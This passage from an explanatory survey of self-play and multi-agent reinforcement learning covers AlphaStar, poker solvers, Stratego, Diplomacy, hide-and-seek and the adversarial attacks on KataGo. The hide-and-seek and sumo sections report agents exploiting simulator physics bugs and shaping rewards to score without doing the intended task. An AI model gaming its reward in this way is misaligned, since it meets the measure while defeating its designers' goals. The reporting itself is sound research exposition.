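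The hypothesis implies that training needs a population of a certain size. If strategies come in layers, each strategy beats all those in lower layers, and cycles occur only within a layer. When the population contains an entire layer, a new policy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer. A smaller population may keep producing policies from the same layer. To test this, the researchers started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with the weakest one that could beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all cases. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no size was enough in the disc game.

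Because the top narrows, a learner that starts out strong needs fewer opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that search, a well-chosen network or imitation of people can let training begin above the widest part. This would fit AlphaGo Zero, whose search made it much stronger than its network alone. But the suggestion assumes the hypothesis holds for full-sized Go, and their experiments used 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The StarCraft data are even weaker evidence because they came from AlphaStar's own training, in which each agent had learned to beat its predecessors. The researchers acknowledge that these data describe AlphaStar's population more than StarCraft itself.

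In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in over a billion online chess games between humans. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and made a table of the average results between groups. Cycles of three were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700. In simulated training on this table, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest strategies.

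The match with the spinning top is less convincing than one would expect from so many games. Each group of players with similar ratings includes many styles, and averaging their results hides the cycles among those styles. When two groups had never played each other, the researchers used the result predicted by Elo ratings, which cannot produce a cycle. Missing results are more likely at ratings with few players, and most players in the data were rated between 1300 and 1700. Some of the peak may therefore be due to how the games were distributed across ratings.

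### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II was the most demanding test of population training. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10²⁶ possibilities. Units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents.

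In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate human games. This alone made their system, AlphaStar, better than 84% of human players. They then trained three kinds of agent in a league and regularly added frozen copies of the agents to it.

- Main agents tried to beat everyone. They met past players in proportion to how often those players beat them, so an opponent that won 60% of its games came up three times as often as one that won 20%. They also played against current main agents, as in ordinary self-play.
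- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters played against all past players and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players. According to Zhang and colleagues, they joined the pool once they won often enough or, for main exploiters, after a set number of training steps. The system periodically reset both kinds to the imitation network so that they would look for something new. The main agents were never reset and had to learn to deal with whatever the exploiters had found.

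A main agent thus practised most against the opponents that beat it, the reverse of the rectified method. It could do this because the exploiters supplied the variety. The league also differs from PSRO in its aim. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains that a main agent tries to beat every member of the population, including those with no weight in the equilibrium.

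StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units. The league had one main agent and one main exploiter for each race, plus six league exploiters. Each of these twelve agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, and together they used as much computation as a single TPU running for about 46 years. The league grew to almost 900 players.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each kind of agent in shorter runs that used one map and one race. The last column of the table compares whole populations in the same way as the Blotto experiments and gives the result as a percentage.

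| League | Elo rating of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the main agents trained without exploiters. The league as a whole improved even more, as we would expect if exploiters mainly remove weaknesses that don't show up in an average rating.

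Another comparison, without exploiters, varied how the main agents' opponents were chosen. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for fictitious self-play. But the plain version won only 46% of games against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, while the other methods won about 70%. It got stronger but forgot how to beat some of its predecessors. An even mixture of self-play and games against difficult past players reached the highest rating, 1,540, and avoided this forgetting.

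Human games mattered more in StarCraft than in Go. An agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually lose when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration is unlikely to discover the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well. The researchers therefore penalised agents for moving away from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarded them for following an opening sampled from human games. Starting from imitation without either measure gave a rating of 1,020, and adding the penalty raised it to 1,400. These runs were short, so they don't prove that StarCraft can't be learned from scratch.

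Exploiters also take a lot of computation to train. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with fewer resources. Training its exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken over ten days between resets. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on its speed and a camera view like a human player's. It reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, all at Grandmaster level, the highest rank, and above 99.8% of ranked players. In the training league, the equilibrium gave little weight to old players, and main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that training was not going in circles. The Battle.net games were a weaker test of this because the opponents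 kept changing and didn't know they were facing AlphaStar. As Vinyals and colleagues note, such games do not measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for a weakness.

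## Seeking an equilibrium in poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

People learned to beat the best StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs as they gained experience against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this may be because the methods that trained those programs do not guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, however long an opponent studies it, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides. Poker researchers therefore built programs that aim for an equilibrium directly.

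### Why a good player must bluff

In chess, a player can look for the best move. This is harder when information is hidden, as in this small betting game. Two players, a bettor and a caller, each put one chip in the pot. The bettor draws a high or a low card with equal probability and keeps it secret. The caller holds a middle card. If the bettor checks, the higher card wins the pot. If the bettor adds a second chip, the caller can fold and lose one chip, or call and play for two.

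The bettor should always bet with the high card. With the low card, a bettor who never bluffs teaches the caller to fold to every bet, and so wins one chip with the high card, loses one with the low card and averages zero. A bettor who always bluffs teaches the caller to call every bet, and again averages zero. Bluffing with a third of low cards does better:

- If the caller always folds, the bettor averages ½ × 1 + ½ × (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1)) = ⅓.
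- If the caller always calls, the bettor averages ½ × 2 + ½ × (⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × (−1)) = ⅓.

Any mixture of calling and folding gives the same result. The caller's best defence is to call two-thirds of bets, because a bluff then loses one chip on average, the same as checking. When both sides play their best strategies, the bettor wins an average of a third of a chip per hand, so players who swap seats after each hand break even.

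An equilibrium player can still profit from an opponent's mistakes, even without noticing them. For example, against this caller, a bettor who always checks, even with the high card, averages zero instead of a third of a chip.

A bet with the high card earns 5/3 chips on average in equilibrium, but only one chip if the bettor never bluffs and the caller knows it. So the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make it with other cards. The kind of search that AlphaGo Zero used fails for this reason. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first, in secret. If the search treats player 2's choice as random, every move looks equally good, so the search might pick rock every time, and player 2 could then win by switching to paper.

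### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most successful poker programs have found their policies with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. It builds on regret matching, which, according to Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. CFR applies regret matching separately at each decision point, which consists of everything the player knows when choosing, such as the player's own cards and the bets so far. Starting from random play, each round has three steps:

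1. For each action a at decision point I, calculate the counterfactual value v(I, a). This is the expected payoff of choosing a, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to I if the player tried to get there.
2. Subtract the value of the player's current mixture of actions. The difference is the regret for not having always chosen a. Add it to a running total, R(a).
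3. In the next round, choose each action in proportion to its positive total, max(R(a), 0). If no total is positive, a common rule is to choose at random.

The final policy averages the policies from all rounds, weighting each round's policy at a decision by how likely the player's own choices in that round were to lead there.

In the betting game, suppose the bettor starts by bluffing with half of low cards and the caller by calling half of bets. With a low card, bluffing then earns −0.5 chips on average and checking earns −1, so the even mixture earns −0.75. The regrets are +0.25 for bluffing and −0.25 for checking. (The half chance of drawing the low card scales both regrets equally, so it can be left out.) Calling also did better than folding. In round two, the bettor therefore always bluffs and the caller always calls. Bluffing now loses two chips and checking loses one, so the total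 regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.75, while the total for bluffing stays at 0.25. In round three, the bettor bluffs with a quarter of low cards, and in round four with none. The latest policy keeps swinging, as in fictitious play, but the average policy approaches bluffing with a third of low cards.

*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that if each player's average regret is at most ε, their average policies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. To see why, let u be player 1's average payoff during training. Player 1's low regret means that no fixed policy could have earned more than u + ε against player 2's average policy. Player 2's low regret means that player 1's average policy earns at least u − ε against anyone. Player 1 can therefore gain at most 2ε by changing policy, and the same argument applies to player 2.

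Regret matching could treat each complete plan for a game as one action, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A player with 20 separate yes-or-no decisions has about a million plans, while CFR stores only 40 regrets, two per decision. Minimising these separately works because the player's total regret is at most the sum of the regrets at the decision points, as *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) explains. Progress can be slow. According to *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018), the guaranteed maximum distance from equilibrium shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds.

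### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for CFR to visit each one even once. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program that used a smaller version of the game with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together in the later betting rounds. CFR produced a "blueprint" policy for this simplified game through self-play. During a match, Libratus computed a more detailed policy for the situation it had reached.

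That calculation had to account for the rest of the game, so Libratus let its imagined opponent choose, for every possible hand, between playing on against the new policy and taking the payoff that the blueprint predicted. A new policy that left any hand open to exploitation would do badly in this calculation. In one small poker game, recalculating the last betting round without this safeguard raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. With the safeguard, exploitability fell to about 10.

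In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals over 20 days and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives the final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. Each night, Libratus calculated responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often, which filled gaps in its simplified version of the game. It also needed detailed calculation during play. Its blueprint, the strategy computed in advance, lost slightly to the previous leading program when used alone, by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, whereas the full program won by 63 ± 28.

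Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker, where an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees against losses. They illustrate this with a game in which players each choose a point on a ring and try to be far from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently picks a different equilibrium, their points will probably not be evenly spaced.

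Pluribus nevertheless used CFR and self-play, with no human games. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. During play, it searched a limited distance ahead and assumed that beyond that point each player might switch among four policies, such as one that folded more often. A policy that always bet with strong hands and never bluffed would therefore do badly in the search.

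In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm's one-tailed tests gave p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. A two-sided 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from about −1 to 97, so the evidence that Pluribus was better is good, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

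### Learning Stratego without search

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until the piece fights. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas hold'em (Sokota, Vinitsky et al., 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). This makes a table of regrets for every decision infeasible. A neural network can replace the table, but averaging the policies from thousands of training rounds takes a lot of memory or introduces errors.

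DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the average by making the latest policy converge. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three steps. The first changes the reward from r to

r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(μ(b)/μ_ref(b)),

where π is the player's policy, μ the opponent's, a and b are their actions, and "ref" marks a reference policy for each player. The first added term is, on average, a KL penalty of strength η for moving away from the reference. The second gives the player whatever the opponent pays, so the game remains zero-sum.

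In the second step, each player increases the probability of actions that earn more than average. Without the penalty, the two policies would circle the equilibrium, but the penalty pulls them inwards until they settle. Because the penalty changes the game, the point where they settle is not the equilibrium of the original game. In the third step, these policies become the new references, and the process repeats.

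Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. With η = 0.2 and references that show heads 99.9% of the time, the players settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads. Applying the same equations again gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. A larger η makes each stage faster and more stable, but keeps the players closer to their references, so more stages may be needed. (Researchers have since adapted this method to human preferences between chatbot answers.)

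DeepNash played Stratego without looking ahead. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in both the annual and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. In one game, it chased an 8 with a Scout, a low-ranking piece, as if the Scout were the powerful 10. The opponent sent a Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the Scout. DeepNash learned without human games, but a former world champion helped find weaknesses in successive versions, and its developers used these findings to improve it.

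The best human Stratego players were still stronger than any program until 2025, when Sokota and colleagues introduced Ataraxos. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the game's most decorated player of all time. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for a weakness. The match therefore tested robustness better than AlphaStar's anonymous games against changing opponents, although one person's failure to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists.

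Ataraxos also used a KL penalty, but its reference policy always chose legal moves at random, and the penalty gradually weakened during training. The learning steps shrank at the same time to prevent cycling. Weakening the penalty too quickly made play predictable and often easy to exploit. Before each move, a second network generated possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos played out the game from each to refine its choice. Training took about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash's and cost about a five-hundredth as much.

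Such careful control of the learning process may not always be necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used ordinary self-play with only a win-or-loss reward to train a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It was therefore stronger than both, but these scores don't measure how much an opponent playing the best response to it could win.

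### Diplomacy and the problem of many equilibria

When players share interests, even a perfect equilibrium policy can fail with an unfamiliar partner. For instance, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. Two copies of a program could learn either rule and never crash, but self-play gives them no way to learn which side people use.

Diplomacy is a board game with the same difficulty. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, and because nobody can conquer the board alone, they form and break alliances. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent from scratch through self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player version, where the equilibrium guarantee applies. But in the seven-player game, it learned to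 play in a way that was incompatible with agents trained on human games.

Meta's next agents used human games as an anchor. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a network to imitate people, then penalised their agents for moving away from it. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best probability for each action is proportional to

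h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where h(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives the action and Q(a) is its expected payoff. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.2 more. With λ = 0.5, the agent chooses B about 14% of the time; with λ = 0.1, about 45%. A smaller λ thus puts more weight on winning and less on playing like a person.

The same method improved the agents' model of how people play and trained them to respond well to that model. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two of the agents had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo.

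Cicero, which Meta presented in the same year, also negotiated in English. It combined planning that was kept close to human play with a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Nothing in self-play from scratch would have led it to use words with their English meanings, because any code shared by two copies would have worked equally well.

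### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score, so coordination failures are easier to isolate. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game and trained a model to imitate human players. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than agents trained to work with it. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to their partner.

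In both Diplomacy and Overcooked, agents learned from human data how people play, which they could not have learned by becoming more skilful through self-play. Go is different because a strange move is still good if it wins, whereas in Overcooked it can ruin the other cook's plan.

Training with varied artificial partners can reduce the need for human data, but only if those partners cover the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a pool of self-play partners that had all learned to make onion soup, the option that earned the most. When a human partner preferred tomatoes, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixed soups.

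CoMeDi, an agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, people averaged 3.25 when they played with an expert human, and CoMeDi was the only agent tested that exceeded this average with human partners, though the evidence for its advantage was modest (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of 5,000 situations that CoMeDi encountered with people, one of the training conventions was more likely than all the others combined. In the rest, no single convention clearly matched, so an agent that had learned only one would often have been poorly prepared.

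## Skills that nobody rewarded, and weaknesses that remained

When two learners compete, progress by one makes the other's task harder. A striker who always shoots left scores until the goalkeeper learns to dive left. The striker then has to find another shot, which gives the goalkeeper a new problem. Competition thus produces a sequence of ever harder tasks that nobody has to design or put in order. Such a sequence is called an autocurriculum, a term that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, credit to a paper by Leibo and others.

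An autocurriculum in Go can only lead to better ways of placing stones, but agents in a simulated physical world can run, push and build, so a reward for winning can produce behaviour that the designers never considered.

### Wrestlers and goalkeepers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in pairs. In the sumo game, an agent received +1,000 for knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring, and −1,000 for losing. Both agents received −1,000 for a draw, so the game was not quite zero-sum. In other games, a blocker tried to stop a runner, or a kicker took penalties against a goalkeeper.

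An agent that cannot stand will almost never win by chance, so the researchers began with an easier reward. At step t, the agent received

r(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) R(t),

where s(t) rewarded basic abilities such as standing and moving forward, and R(t) was the result of the contest, paid only at the last step. The weight α fell to zero during roughly the first 10–15% of training.

After the reward for basic abilities such as standing and walking faded out, the agents learned much more. Blockers raised their hands, and runners learned to duck. Some wrestlers used their heads to knock opponents over, and one stepped aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Kickers darted left and right in front of the goalkeeper before shooting. The reward had no term for any of these skills. Agents that kept receiving the reward for basic abilities throughout training lost by a wide margin to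 agents for which it had faded out. The wrestlers that kept receiving it mostly stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, which earned points without winning.

Humanoid wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of games against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that trained against randomly chosen versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Even when old versions were included, agents that trained for a long time became good against their own opponents but worse against opponents from a separate training run.

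To see whether the skills carried over, the researchers removed the opponent and exposed an agent trained in sumo wrestling to gusts of wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had learned to walk alone. At the strongest, the figures were 123 and 95. But the wrestler had practised keeping its balance while an opponent pushed it, and the walker had not. The test therefore shows that wrestling helps with a similar task, but not that competition teaches balance better than practice in the wind would.

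### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. In each five-minute game, two teams tried to take each other's flags on a new, randomly generated map. The agents received only the screen image and the points on the scoreboard.

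Agents that trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing, because one result couldn't show which of thousands of actions had helped. The researchers therefore trained 30 agents together and gave each its own internal reward, which assigned a value to each scoring event, such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play according to these values. From time to time, the system replaced a weak agent and its internal reward with an altered copy of a stronger agent and its reward, so values that led to more wins spread through the population. Match results determined which internal rewards survived, whereas a reward model is trained on human opinions.

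On maps that neither side had seen, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and had better aim. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human level, the agents still won more often than people did. The agents also learned familiar human tactics, such as waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear.

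Two professional games testers played repeatedly against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6%, but twelve hours is a short time to look for a weakness.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI built a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers could grab objects or lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider received +1 at every step when all hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for going too far outside the arena, but nothing directly rewarded them for using the boxes or ramps.

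| Approximate games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
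| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Seekers could ride a box because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when off the ground, and a box moved with the agent that had grabbed it. Other agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics, and some hiders fled the arena behind boxes. A reward based on a real outcome does not prevent this, because the seekers did find the hiders, though by a method that works only in a faulty simulation.

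The stages also depended on random variation between games, and fewer stages appeared when the researchers reduced it. Baker and colleagues doubted that this arena would produce a seventh stage, so an autocurriculum can run out when there is nothing more to discover in the environment.

The trained hide-and-seek agents then attempted five new tasks in the same simulated world, with some further training on each. The comparison agents either started from scratch or had first been rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups at returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration-rewarded agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall.

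The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had played hundreds of millions of games with shelters ended up no better at this than agents trained from scratch, and learned slightly more slowly. OpenAI concluded that its agents could move boxes precisely during hide-and-seek but could not use the skill elsewhere without a lot of further training. Baker and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the network had mixed the skill with everything else about the game, so further training could not easily separate it.

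### Opponents who look for a weakness

Training against a changing opponent protects an agent from learning to beat one opponent instead of learning the game. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared an agent trained only against a fixed program with one trained through self-play. The first agent beat the fixed program by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1 but lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7. However, a self-play agent also meets a limited range of opponents, since they all come from its own training.

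OpenAI Five, a self-play system for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, faced a much wider range of opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it beat OG, the reigning world champions, and won over 99% of its games in OpenAI Arena, an event open to the public. A few teams still beat it. Those losses could be bad luck, but Brown and Sandholm observed that people improved against the program with experience, which suggests that some had found weaknesses they could use again.

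### How a weak player beat KataGo

A more thorough test is to train an opponent solely to beat one program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) did this with KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did and is far stronger than any person. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random moves and played early versions of KataGo before later ones. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

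The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring. This could be seen as a quirk of the scoring. The researchers added a simple rule against early passing, which stopped the attack completely, and then trained another adversary.

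The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Without search, it lost every game. More search helped, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
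| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and neither side starts with an advantage, a 97.3% win rate averages 0.946 points per game. KataGo's exploitability with that amount of search is therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. No ordinary rating would have revealed this weakness, because the adversary was a poor player. Amateurs beat it easily, professionals beat amateurs, KataGo beats professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the strict layered version of the spinning top, in which each strategy beats everything in the layers below.

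The attack was a general plan that a person could learn, rather than a memorised sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and used the same plan without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and could win even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other players used the plan against several more leading programs.

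### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers soon began starting a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether these versions could also withstand new attacks, and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds, much as AlphaStar trained with exploiters. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network.

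| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
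| Same program | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

These defences gave some protection. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against a fixed attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think practice against a large enough collection of attacks might work. They also suggest PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, but did not test either.

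KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The resulting program reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

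They consider self-play a likely cause. Game results correct a wrong evaluation only if the position comes up. When both players overrate the safety of a ring, neither has a reason to attack it, so the mistake rarely loses a game. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had practised with many ring positions and still lost to rings of a slightly different size or shape, which people found no harder to handle. The networks were also poor at generalising from the examples they had.

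Self-play made KataGo extremely strong in the Go positions it produced but left errors in positions it seldom reached. This happened even though Go should be a favourable case for robustness, since the rules are fixed and the opponent can only place stones or pass. Playing strength is therefore not evidence of how a program will cope with situations outside its training, which has to be tested separately in each new setting.

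### Driving among copies

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested self-play outside games in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, training a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without any recordings of human drivers. A single network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world. The reward was more detailed than a win or loss. Agents earned points for reaching their destinations and keeping to their lanes, and lost points for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each agent had to adapt as the others improved, even though driving is not a zero-sum game, since both road users lose in a crash.

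The researchers added variety to self-play by stretching, flipping and distorting eight synthetic maps, and by giving each agent different weights for the parts of its reward. Some agents drove cautiously, many ran red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Agents could not see each other's weights, so each had to be ready for all of these behaviours. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors, and cost less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. The agents learned to take turns when two lanes merged and to turn around when an accident blocked the road, although nobody had scripted either situation.

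The researchers then tested the policy on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. It beat the best earlier system on each, although those systems were built specifically for that benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed all 202 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to other road users, sensor errors, or scenarios that began with vehicles already overlapping.

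This is strong evidence of transfer, because nuPlan and Waymax use maps of real places and Gigaflow had trained only on synthetic ones. The scenarios lasted only 8 to 14 seconds, though. Simple rule-based models controlled the other cars, even those that followed the recorded paths of human drivers, so the tests did not measure how people would respond to the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of over 3 million kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a self-play evaluation, in which the surrounding cars were driven by copies of the same policy. The 2026 project tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software, but its models did not perform as well.

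More self-play also doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the training roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies trained purely by self-play in rule-based traffic. Their at-fault collision rate was 42.8% after training on 10 maps, 28.9% with 100 maps, 5.8% with 1,000, and 3.8% with 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 100-map training reduced the rate to 16.8%.

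Real driving differs from these simulations in two more ways. First, Gigaflow's policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a paper from June 2026, describes a first attempt at large-scale self-play from simulated camera images. Second, real cars share the road with human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may drive unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Self-play agents had a similar problem coordinating with people in Overcooked.

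## How comparisons become one score, and what the averaging discards

The driving agents learned from events that a program can detect, such as a collision or a red light. No such event identifies a tactful letter or a clear summary, but people can read two summaries and choose the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a reward.

### Comparisons instead of marks

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score them consistently. They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real rewards from the learner. Contractors read one or two sentences about the goal, then chose between clips every three to five seconds.

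With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. In one task, human choices worked better than computer-generated choices based on the real reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Atari games were harder, and after 5,500 comparisons an agent still could not finish the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human choices beat agents trained on the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer to one.

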